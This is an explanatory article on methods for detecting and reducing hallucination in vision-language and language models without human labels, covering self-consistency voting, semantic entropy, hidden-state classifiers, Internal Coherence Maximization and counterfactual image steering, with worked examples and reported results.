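# Editing model behaviour without human labels: automatic supervision signals, their failures and how to check them

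## What it means to edit a model without human labels

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. When asked to describe a photo of a dog on a bare beach, it may write that the dog is lying in the shade of a tree, even though the photo contains no tree. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning fluent output that the input or the facts do not support. To correct it, a person usually compares the caption with the photo and marks the tree as wrong. This mark is a gold label, a right-or-wrong verdict from a trusted reference. With enough gold labels, developers can train the model to stop making such errors. Other methods work without human labels, taking the correction from the model's own outputs or from inputs deliberately altered so that the right answer follows from the alteration.

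A model's own answers can provide a correction to its description of a photo, even if nobody looks at the photo. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that much of this research tests, described a clock on a wall where there was none. When then asked whether the image contained a clock, the same model answered no. A program can detect this contradiction. The "no" serves as a self-generated label, which is a label taken from the model's own outputs or internal states and used in place of a gold label.

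### Weights and hidden states

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), treats patches of an image as tokens too, and passes them all through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that later layers compute from. Hidden states contain some information about whether the model is hallucinating. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) trained linear classifiers on hidden states to tell invented objects from real ones, and the classifiers worked best about halfway up the stack.

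Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples to make favoured outputs more likely. This changes the model's weights, the numbers set during its original training. In preference fine-tuning, each example contains a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

An inference-time edit leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model answers, a program adds a vector to some of its hidden states or subtracts one, and the remaining layers use the changed states. The original behaviour returns when the program is switched off.

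### The four parts of a pipeline

Every method needs a source for its supervision signal, which determines which outputs the procedure favours and which it avoids. In the clock case, the source is the model's own yes/no answer. The method also needs a contrast between two inputs or outputs that ideally differ only in the property the edit should change, such as a caption with the clock and the same caption without it. The edit uses that contrast to produce new weights or shift hidden states. Somebody then has to check, on photos not used in the edit, whether the invented objects are gone and what else the edit removed.

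A flaw in the supervision signal can go undetected when the edited model is checked. Suppose the captions without invented objects are also shorter than those with them. The edit may then teach the model to write less, and it will still pass a check that counts only invented objects.

### What "annotation-free" can mean

Papers describe their methods as label-free, self-supervised or annotation-free, and these words cover at least three different claims.

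The most modest meaning of "without human labels" is that nobody labelled anything new. The method may still depend heavily on old annotations. Chen and colleagues call their training method self-calibration, and part of its reward comes from the model's own check of each sentence. Another part drops to zero whenever a finished caption names an object that is missing from the human-made object list for that photo in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Wang and Lai accurately describe their caption filter as label-free at deployment, but they used human annotations on 1,160 development images to decide which layers to read.

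A stronger claim is that no human labels enter the pipeline at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Its procedure has a pretrained language model label a set of examples and searches for a labelling in which each label is easy to predict from the others. It uses no outside reference apart from hand-written rules of logic, such as the rule that two different answers to a sum cannot both be true. The researchers did use an outside reference afterwards to measure how well the procedure had worked, as did Chen and colleagues and Wang and Lai. In practice, then, "no human labels" tends to describe how researchers made an edit and seldom how they checked it.

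A stricter definition can also rule out help from a second model. The inference-time edit in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2025) needs no external annotation, but it does need a separate image generator to reconstruct a picture from the caption.

These differences start to matter when someone applies a method to a new kind of data, such as X-rays. There is no COCO-style object list for X-rays, and a generator trained on everyday pictures may produce poor ones.

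### The case for leaving people out

Cost is usually the first argument for doing without human labels, but its strength depends on the task. For *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a test set of long captions with marked errors, an annotation company charged 12 yuan to check an accurate caption and 17 yuan for one that contained a hallucination, because close comparison takes more mental effort. For *DreamRealm* (2026), annotators only had to say whether an edited image supported a proposed answer. Each checked 500 samples an hour at 0.0568 yuan a sample, less than a two-hundredth of the price of checking a caption. The savings from machine labelling can also be modest. According to *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), having GPT-4o mark hallucinated passages of text cost an estimated $535, against very roughly $3,000 for a similar human-labelled set. Cost seems a good reason to automate the checking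 of long, detailed outputs, but a rather poor one for simple questions such as whether an image contains a dog.

Labelling is also a recurring expense. A marked caption records a mistake that one model made at one time, and after a round of training the model makes different ones. Marking may also get harder as models improve. In the captions that people checked for *HalDec-Bench* (2025), the errors of strong captioning models were often too subtle to spot at first glance.

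Why not reuse good answers from somewhere else? Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, give a mathematical reason. Preference fine-tuning, they argue, only reweights what the model would have written anyway:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × a weight that rises with the answer's reward

The weight has an upper limit. If the model would have produced a correct caption once in a billion attempts, a thousandfold boost raises that only to once in a million, and the model's most likely wrong caption remains more likely. They also prove that one training step on a borrowed answer does not narrow the gap between the most likely wrong token and any correct token other than the one in that answer. Training does make the token in the answer more likely, so the proof does not show that borrowed answers cannot work.

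An experiment by Chen and colleagues also favours training on the model's own mistakes. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on between 2,500 and 10,000 captions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's score on a yes/no object test fell below its starting point of 85.87%, and fell further as they added data. They attribute this to LLaVA learning to mention small details it cannot make out, and so learning to guess. Training on the model's own mistakes does not by itself remove the need for labels, since Yu and colleagues still give the correct answer to the classifier that sorts their model's outputs.

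On some tasks, human labels are not very accurate. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The label-free procedure reached 80%, the same as with gold labels. The task is odd, and its gold labels exist only because the bloggers had stated their gender. People are still decent judges of objects in photographs, so this argument applies more strongly to the harder tasks developers want models to do.

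### Why there might be a signal at all

A method that edits a model without human labels still needs a substitute for them. These methods depend on one or more of three assumptions, each of which can fail.

Majority voting assumes that correct answers agree while errors scatter. If a model does the same sum twenty times, the right answer is always the same number while the wrong ones can vary, so the most frequent answer is a reasonable guess. When models describe images, the objects they invent scatter much less. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) studied four models in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* and found that 42 to 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most common objects in the COCO image dataset. In photos with a dining table, 56 to 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables. A model that adds a chair to every table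 will probably do so each time it is sampled. This is a shared error, a labelling mistake that pushes in the same direction on many examples, so more data does not average it out, and training on such votes can entrench it.

Another assumption is that judging is easier than producing. Chen and colleagues took captions of 500 photos and deleted every invented object that the model denied when asked about it directly. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49% to 36%. They suggest that a direct question leaves less room for habits of language than free description does. The test slightly overstates the model's ability, because they asked only about objects already known to be invented and so could not measure how many real ones it would have denied. Wang and Lai asked about both kinds. Their models denied 44 to 62% of their own inventions and answered yes to the rest, with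 probabilities that overlap those for real objects, so no cut-off separates the two. Some models lack this ability altogether. In 2023 tests by Li and colleagues, one model answered yes to almost every question about an object, whether or not the object was present.

The last assumption is that whoever alters an input knows what changed. If somebody paints the tree out of a photo, every caption that mentions the tree becomes false, so nobody has to label the new image by hand. The edited photo is a counterfactual input, meaning an input changed in a known way so that an answer true of the original becomes false, or the reverse. The assumption fails when the edit leaves half the trunk behind or removes a bench as well. *DreamRealm* builds edited images of this sort, but still used twelve professional annotators to confirm that each image supported its assigned answer and to discard the doubtful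 cases.

### Counting invented objects

Most of the evidence on hallucination in captions comes from two tests. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those that people have recorded for the photo. It comes in two versions, and researchers should report recall next to both:

- CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions
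- CHAIR-I = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- Recall = real objects mentioned ÷ all real objects in the photos

Lower is better for CHAIR and higher for recall. Take four made-up captions.

| Objects in the photo | Objects in the caption | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| dog, person, frisbee, bench | dog, person, frisbee | none |
| cat, laptop, chair, book | cat, laptop, clock | clock |
| person, bicycle, car, bench, backpack | person, bicycle | none |
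| pizza, dining table | pizza, dining table, fork, cup | fork, cup |

Two of the four captions mention an invented object, so CHAIR-S is 50%. The captions mention 12 objects, 3 of them invented, so CHAIR-I is 25%. The photos contain 15 objects and the captions mention 9 of those, so recall is 60%. If an edit removes only the fork, CHAIR-I drops to 2 in 11, or 18%, while CHAIR-S stays at 50% because the last caption still mentions the invented cup.

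Suppose an edit reduces each caption to one safe object (a dog, a cat, a person or a pizza). Both CHAIR scores fall to zero, but recall also falls, to 4 in 15, or 27%. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) includes recall among its measures to guard against this. Wang and Lai measured the trade-off on LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they set their filter to reject a fifth of all object mentions, CHAIR-S fell from 50.0% to 29.2% and recall only from 80.1% to 77.8%. At a setting that rejected half, CHAIR-S fell to 3.6% and recall to 53.7%.

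CHAIR would have missed the tree on the beach because trees are not among the 80 kinds of object it counts. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes an open-vocabulary alternative, OpenCHAIR, which uses a language model to decide which of the mentioned objects are invented. That language model is a judge model, a model that grades another model's answers, and any mistakes it makes affect the score.

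The score also depends on the wording of the request. Li and colleagues got a CHAIR-I of 10.5% from LLaVA when they asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description", which produced longer text. CHAIR also makes mistakes because it matches words without regard to context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, where CHAIR counts the people as invented. It also misses an invented second person if the photo already contains one, and it counts the colour orange as a fruit. With a recent model, such mistakes can make up most of the hallucinations it counts. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Wang and Lai traced 127 of 440 supposed hallucinations to miscounts of this general kind. After their strictest filtering, 137 remained,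 of which 123 were miscounts.

Li and colleagues designed the other test, POPE, to avoid parsing captions. The model answers yes or no to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version uses 500 COCO photos with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The absent objects are drawn at random, from the most common objects in the collection ("popular"), or from those that most often appear alongside what the photo contains ("adversarial", usually the hardest). The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with the share of present objects that get a yes. F1 can be misleading, because a model that always answers yes is right half the time and still scores 66.7%. POPE also reveals little about how a model describes images freely. For example, Wang and Lai's filter does not change POPE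 results, because it acts only when the model names an object in a caption.

The gold labels behind POPE contain errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked all 500 photos and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Many models already get more than 90% of both kinds of question right, so errors of this size are enough to change how they rank. The corrections also changed how individual answers were scored in *SpecLook* (2026), a method that lets a model answer after a single look at the image when that seems safe. Of the 234 single-look answers counted as wrong under the original labels, 137 were right under the corrected labels, 41 were dropped as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

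## Getting labels from the model's own answers

The label for LLaVA's invented clock came from a contradiction between a caption and a yes/no answer. Most tasks don't provide such a convenient signal, so developers have looked for other sources of self-generated labels. Some require only the text a model produces. Others require access to its hidden states, a few dozen gold labels, or enough computing time for the model to label and relabel thousands of examples.

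### Votes among repeated answers

Take a question with two possible answers. A developer samples the model's answer 15 times and labels the question by majority vote. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right and the samples are independent, the chance that at least eight are right comes from the binomial distribution:

P(majority right) = sum over k from 8 to 15 of C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k) ≈ 0.79

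Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 15. On a question where each sample has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 0.21. Voting exaggerates the model's existing tendency to be right or wrong on a question, and more samples exaggerate it further. With 101 samples, the two probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02.

The favourable half of this result is the Condorcet jury theorem. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes two options and an odd number of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong.

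If a developer samples one question 15 times, the samples are independent, as the calculation assumes. But the calculation also assumes that the model has a 60% chance of being right on that particular question, and a developer usually knows only the average over many questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, which still averages 60%. The majority of 15 samples is then right almost every time on the easy half and 5% of the time on the hard half. About 52.5% of the labels are right, compared with 60% if the developer samples each question once.

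*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which concerns panels of judge models, separates the correlation that comes from shared difficulty from any dependence beyond it. Repeated samples from one model have only the shared difficulty, and in the example that is enough to spoil the vote. Over many questions it appears as a correlation ρ between the correctness of any two votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for groups of agents that works equally well for repeated samples. If N votes are each right with average probability p, the share of right votes has

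variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance approaches zero as N grows. In the example ρ is 0.375, so 15 votes reduce the variance as much as about 2.4 independent votes would, and a million votes would be equivalent to fewer than 2.7.

Taking a majority vote across different models does not always improve accuracy. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on the same stocks and dates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time. Three voters with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached 64.9%.

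The size of the majority carries information too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right when it leads by d votes:

P(right, given a lead of d) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If the probability p that each of the model's answers is right is 60%, an 8–7 majority is right 60% of the time and a 12–3 majority 97.5% of the time. Discarding close votes therefore gives a developer cleaner labels, provided p is above one half. If p is 40%, a 12–3 majority is right only 2.5% of the time. A wide margin shows only that the model answers consistently, and it can be consistently wrong, as when captioning models add chairs to their descriptions of dining tables.

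### Agreement in meaning

Voting requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for paragraphs. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, avoided this problem by checking one long answer against others to the same prompt. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then sampled 20 alternatives to each with more randomness in the choice of words. A language model then judged whether each alternative supported each sentence of the original passage. A sentence's score is the fraction of alternatives that don't support it. If a passage gives a birthplace that only two of the 20 alternatives support, that sentence scores 0.9 and is probably invented.

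Human annotators had marked 73% of the sentences as at least partly false, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 73%. Ranking them by this score raised it to 93%, compared with 88% for the best ranking based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. Four samples worked nearly as well as 20. The best results came from using ChatGPT as the checker, so they were not strictly self-checks. GPT-3 could check its own passages, though somewhat less well.

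Semantic entropy measures the spread of meaning directly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version of the formula that needs only the group sizes:

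semantic entropy = − sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × log(that share)

If seven of ten answers mean one thing, two mean another and one means a third, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. A developer sets an entropy cut-off and labels answers to questions above it as suspect.

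The program can group answers incorrectly. The researchers asked the model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. The program put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790, and a classifier trained on hidden states with gold labels scored 0.687. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different collection from the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it uses no training questions.

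Farquhar and colleagues claim success with semantic entropy only for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant in one sample and a neighbouring one in the next. Semantic entropy detects this inconsistency, but they note that it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

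Both methods scored lower in later tests. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.595 and approximations of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, tried both methods on two newer models and four question sets. Semantic entropy ranged from 0.587 to 0.687 and SelfCheckGPT from 0.570 to 0.802. Both papers were presenting rival methods, so their numbers deserve some suspicion. On Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.802 on trivia questions but 0.570 on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. We would expect this gap if repeated errors are the problem. On the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, SelfCheckGPT scored about the same on both sets, so repeated errors are probably not the only problem.

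### Labels from hidden states

Repeated sampling multiplies the cost of every label. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, needed one answer per question. They collected a model's answers without labels and recorded the hidden state of the last token of each at a chosen layer. After subtracting the average, they applied singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. Each answer then receives a score based on the top k directions:

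score = (1/k) × sum over the k directions of (spread of all answers along the direction) × (position of this answer along it)²

A high score means the answer lies far from the centre. The reasoning is that most answers are truthful and lie close together, while hallucinated ones lie further out. Answers scoring above a cut-off are labelled "hallucinated" and the rest "truthful", and a small classifier is trained on these labels. The classifier worked better than the raw score.

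On LLaMA-2-7B's answers to TruthfulQA, the classifier scored 0.786, compared with 0.810 for one trained on gold labels. Directions also transferred between question sets. Those that Du and colleagues found on trivia answers scored 0.763 when applied to TruthfulQA.

Du and colleagues still used gold labels, choosing the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off on 100 validation questions with reference answers. The reasoning behind the score is also fragile. The score measures distance from the centre, not truth, and when most answers to a hard question set are wrong, there is no reason to expect the truthful ones to be near the centre. In Park and colleagues' retest, which shares two authors with *HaloScope*, the method scored 0.813 on TruthfulQA with Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.706 with Llama 3.1 8B. On the Llama answers, checking how improbable the words were did slightly better, at 0.714.

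Park and colleagues' own method, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, starts with a few gold labels: 32 answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other question sets. Once the model has finished an answer, a program feeds the question and answer back in and adds a vector v to every token's hidden state at one layer:

new hidden state = old hidden state + λ × v

λ sets the strength of the vector v. Training changes v but not the model's weights, and pushes the final-layer states of truthful answers into one cluster and those of hallucinated answers into another. The vector doesn't affect what the model writes, because the program adds it only afterwards, to sort the answers.

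The program then labels the unlabelled answers by assigning each one to a cluster, while keeping the overall share of hallucinated answers the same as in the small labelled set. Park and colleagues kept the 128 least uncertain assignments and trained v again on those plus the original examples. These extra labels were 95% accurate on TruthfulQA and 89% on trivia. Accuracy fell as they kept more, to 82% on TruthfulQA and 87% on trivia for the largest sets they tried.

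With Llama 3.1 8B, training on 32 gold labels alone gave a TruthfulQA score of 0.809. Adding the self-generated labels raised it to 0.842, closing much of the gap to the 0.855 reached with gold labels for every answer. Eight gold labels were too few. The constraint on shares also means that the labelled answers should be a random sample. If a developer picks 32 striking hallucinations, the program will label too many of the other answers as hallucinations.

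### Internal Coherence Maximization

All of these methods score answers one question at a time or by their position in a cloud. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the procedure that Wen and colleagues use to have a pretrained model label its own training data, looks at how the labels of different examples fit together. Each example is a claim that is either true or false, such as "This solution to the sum is correct" or "Response A is more helpful than response B". For a set D of claims with labels, the procedure tries to maximise

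U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To compute it, a program hides one claim's label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and sums the results. I(D) is inconsistency, the number of label pairs that break a simple rule of logic. α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

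Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, nor can claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. Each broken rule counts twice because the formula includes each pair in both orders.

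| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 1 | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.4 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.0 | −102.2 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −6.4 | −321.9 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.2 | −14.3 |

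Mutual predictability rules out the third row, where the labels follow no common idea. But it favours the last row, because a label is very easy to guess when all the labels are the same, and the inconsistency term is meant to prevent this. When Wen and colleagues removed that term, the labels for pairs of chatbot responses almost always collapsed into a single value, though this was rare on TruthfulQA. Consistency alone is also too weak, since the second row is perfectly consistent even though every label is reversed. Contrast-Consistent Search, an earlier method that uses only consistency, reached 63% on TruthfulQA, compared with 91% for ICM.

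Logic alone does not favour the first row over the second. The first is chosen only because pretraining led the model to assign a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless" than to its opposite.

The last column shows a practical difficulty. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and at that weight the all-true labelling beats the sensible one. They report that maximising U alone leaves many contradictions, so their search repairs contradictions directly. Trying every labelling of a few thousand claims is impossible, and the search builds one up gradually:

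1. Pick eight claims at random, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim. It may already have a label, which gives the search a chance to correct old mistakes. Unlabelled claims with a logical link to labelled ones come up far more often.
3. Show the model the other labelled claims and take the label it finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest U.
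5. Compare U before and after. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell by some amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step is simulated annealing. A change that lowers U by 2 is accepted 82% of the time when T is 10 and 14% when T is 1. Early on, when T is high, the search can therefore leave a poor arrangement that no single improvement would fix.

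Suppose the search on the four claims begins by wrongly labelling claim 1 true. It soon picks claim 2 because the two are logically linked. With only the wrong label as an example, the model may label claim 2 true as well. The repair step then compares labelling claim 1 true and claim 2 false with the reverse. If the model's general knowledge outweighs the bad example, the search chooses the reverse, which corrects the starting error. Claims 3 and 4 are then easier to label, since the labelled pair suggests what "harmless" means. Wen and colleagues tested the worst case on TruthfulQA by making all eight starting labels wrong, and accuracy dropped only moderately. On average the search needed two to four steps per claim.

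### What ICM achieved

After the search, the developer fine-tunes the model on the labels or puts them in its prompt. Wen and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 models on four tasks: TruthfulQA, checking worked solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. For comparison, they also trained models on labels from ten GPT-4o votes per example. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models.

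| Task | Trained on gold or human labels | Trained on GPT-4o's majority votes | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM beats human labels only on Alpaca, where the human training labels were weaker because each came from one annotator, while the test labels came from a vote of four. On author gender, people did little better than guessing, so relying on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

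Llama may have seen these public tests during pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not check the training data, but they note that without any labels the models did little better than guessing, at about 60% on TruthfulQA and 48% on GSM8K, which would be odd if they had memorised the answers.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some gold labels so that the set was only as accurate as ICM's labels. Training on ICM's labels still produced better models. They suspect that ICM's labels agree better with what the model had already learned about the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels are also systematic, which makes them harder to spot than random ones.

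In the largest test, the researchers trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, each with a different reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. They trained one reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by ICM and the other on high-quality human labels. The two assistants got about the same average score, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The scores came from a third reward model, used in production for Claude 4 Opus, so they may not reflect what users would prefer.

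With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 examples, human labels gave a more accurate reward model on average than ICM did. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, and only the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. But ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs gave a reward model that was six points better than one trained on 512 human labels. ICM seems most useful when good labels are scarce, and it cannot teach the model a skill it lacks.

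Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked ICM to label pairs of poems by quality, with only one poem in each pair using the word. ICM did no better than guessing. Its labels may have been coherent, but they reflected some other idea of a good poem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) suggests that the good results on standard tests may be too optimistic for a related reason, since real data often contain conspicuous patterns unrelated to truth.

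### Why coherent labels might be true

It is not obvious why labels that predict one another should also be correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain it as a form of regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions that keeps a learner from fitting accidents in its data. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

coherence = log₂ p(answer 1) + log₂ p(answer 2, given answer 1) + log₂ p(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) + …

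With the sign reversed, this formula gives the number of bits needed to write down the answers in a code based on the model's probabilities, so coherent answers need fewer bits. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it conditions each answer on all the others rather than only the earlier ones.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. Mustard is the most popular choice for burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is the most popular for fries, also at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Answering each question separately gives mustard and ketchup, even though the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both.

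The link to accuracy comes from a bound. Suppose a developer has N gold labels and wants answers to a larger set of questions. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between accuracy on the labelled questions and accuracy on all of them is at most

√((−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 gold labels and δ at 5%, the gap is at most 23 percentage points for answers that take 50 bits to write down. For answers that take 500 bits, the limit is 71 points, which guarantees very little. The guarantee is tighter for more coherent answers.

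Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, a worst-case lower bound on accuracy is highest when the code's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available approximation to that process, because its training data are the largest available sample. In their account, the supervision in "unsupervised" methods comes from the pretraining data.

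That is a large assumption about the pretrained model. It is reasonable for school maths and everyday facts, but it fails for the sun poems because nothing in the pretraining data points to that preference. One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such theories contradict the pretraining data and so take more bits to describe, though they leave open whether this is enough to single out the right answers. Their reply is weakest for falsehoods that are widespread in the data, the same repeated errors that semantic entropy fails to detect.

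The proof also doesn't cover ICM as people use it, because it applies to coherence combined with gold labels, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture, with an informal argument, that coherence under a well-trained model is enough by itself. They did not compare coherence with other penalties in practice, and they say that a method with the best worst-case guarantee can still perform worse than others on typical problems.

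Pushing coherence too far can make a model's answers less accurate, as one experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows. A Llama model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 46% and came about halfway through. Picking the best round afterwards exaggerates the peak somewhat, but many runs evidently got worse after it. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, but to know when to stop, a developer needs a way to measure accuracy, which usually means gold labels.

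### Choosing a source

The choice of method depends first on how much access a developer has to the model. A developer who can see only the model's text can use votes for short answers and semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT for longer ones. HaloScope and the Truthfulness Separator Vector need hidden states, which in practice means a model with public weights. ICM needs the model's probabilities for each label, and preferably a strong pretrained model that has not yet had chat training. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than gold labels with an eight-billion-parameter Llama and matched them with the 70-billion-parameter version. It works well for yes/no judgements that can naturally contradict one another, but poorly for open-ended answers.

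The kind of error a model makes matters more than access. Agreement between samples is easy to get and a fairly good signal when the model's mistakes vary from sample to sample, but when it makes the same mistake every time, more samples only make the wrong label look more reliable. A developer can tell which case applies by checking about a hundred labels by hand, which is enough to estimate their accuracy to within about ten percentage points. HaloScope needed that many reference answers anyway to choose its settings. A developer willing to collect them might as well add the 32 to 64 that the Truthfulness Separator Vector requires, since it did much better in Park and colleagues' tests.

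The experiments with these methods all used text. Agreement between a model's answers is harder to use as a label for image captions, because captioning models often mention the same common objects when they aren't in the picture. Asking the model directly about an object catches only some of these errors. To catch the rest, a developer needs a label that doesn't depend on the model's answers about the picture, and one way to get it is to change the picture.

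## Editing hidden states with generated counterfactual images

One way to make a counterfactual image, used by Shi and colleagues, is to have the model describe a photo and pass the description to an image generator. If the description mentions a tree on a beach that has none, the generated image will probably contain a tree, and comparing it with the photo reveals an error that looks normal in the text. They repeat this process for every photo.

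*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIPHER, which alters thousands of photos once, in advance, and uses them to look for directions in the hidden states that are associated with hallucination. It then removes those directions from the hidden states each time the model answers. Both methods make their edits at inference time.

### Drawing the caption

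The method of Shi and colleagues has four steps:

1. The model describes the photo I.
2. FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, draws a picture I′ from the description.
3. The model's own image encoder and projector turn both pictures into vectors, f(I) and f(I′). The projector converts the encoder's output into the format that the language part of the model takes as input.
4. The model describes the photo again. This time a program changes the hidden state K of every image token at one chosen layer:

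K′ = K + α f(I) − β f(I′)

The original photo is a positive anchor, which pulls the hidden states towards it, and the drawn picture is a negative anchor, which pushes them away. The pull has strength α and the push has strength β, both normally 0.1. When α and β are equal, whatever the two pictures have in common cancels out.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and no single one stands for a tree. For simplicity, suppose each picture's vector had just three numbers, for dog, frisbee and tree. Each number is 1 if the encoder detects the object and 0 if it doesn't. The photo shows a dog and a frisbee on a beach with no tree.

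| Case | f(I) | f(I′) | Change to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caption invents a tree | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, −0.1) |
| The caption leaves out the frisbee | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, +0.1, 0) |
| The caption is right, but the generator adds a tree | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, −0.1) |
| The encoder mistakes a beach umbrella for a tree, and the caption repeats the mistake | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

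The edit lowers the number for the invented tree and leaves the dog and frisbee numbers unchanged. If the frisbee was omitted instead, the edit raises its number, so the method can in principle restore missing objects as well as remove invented ones.

If the generator adds a tree that the caption doesn't mention, the effect is the same as if the caption had invented it. This is harmless here because the photo has no tree. But the generator could also draw a frisbee that is in the photo but not the caption, because dogs on beaches often have one. The frisbee would then cancel out, and the caption's omission would go uncorrected.

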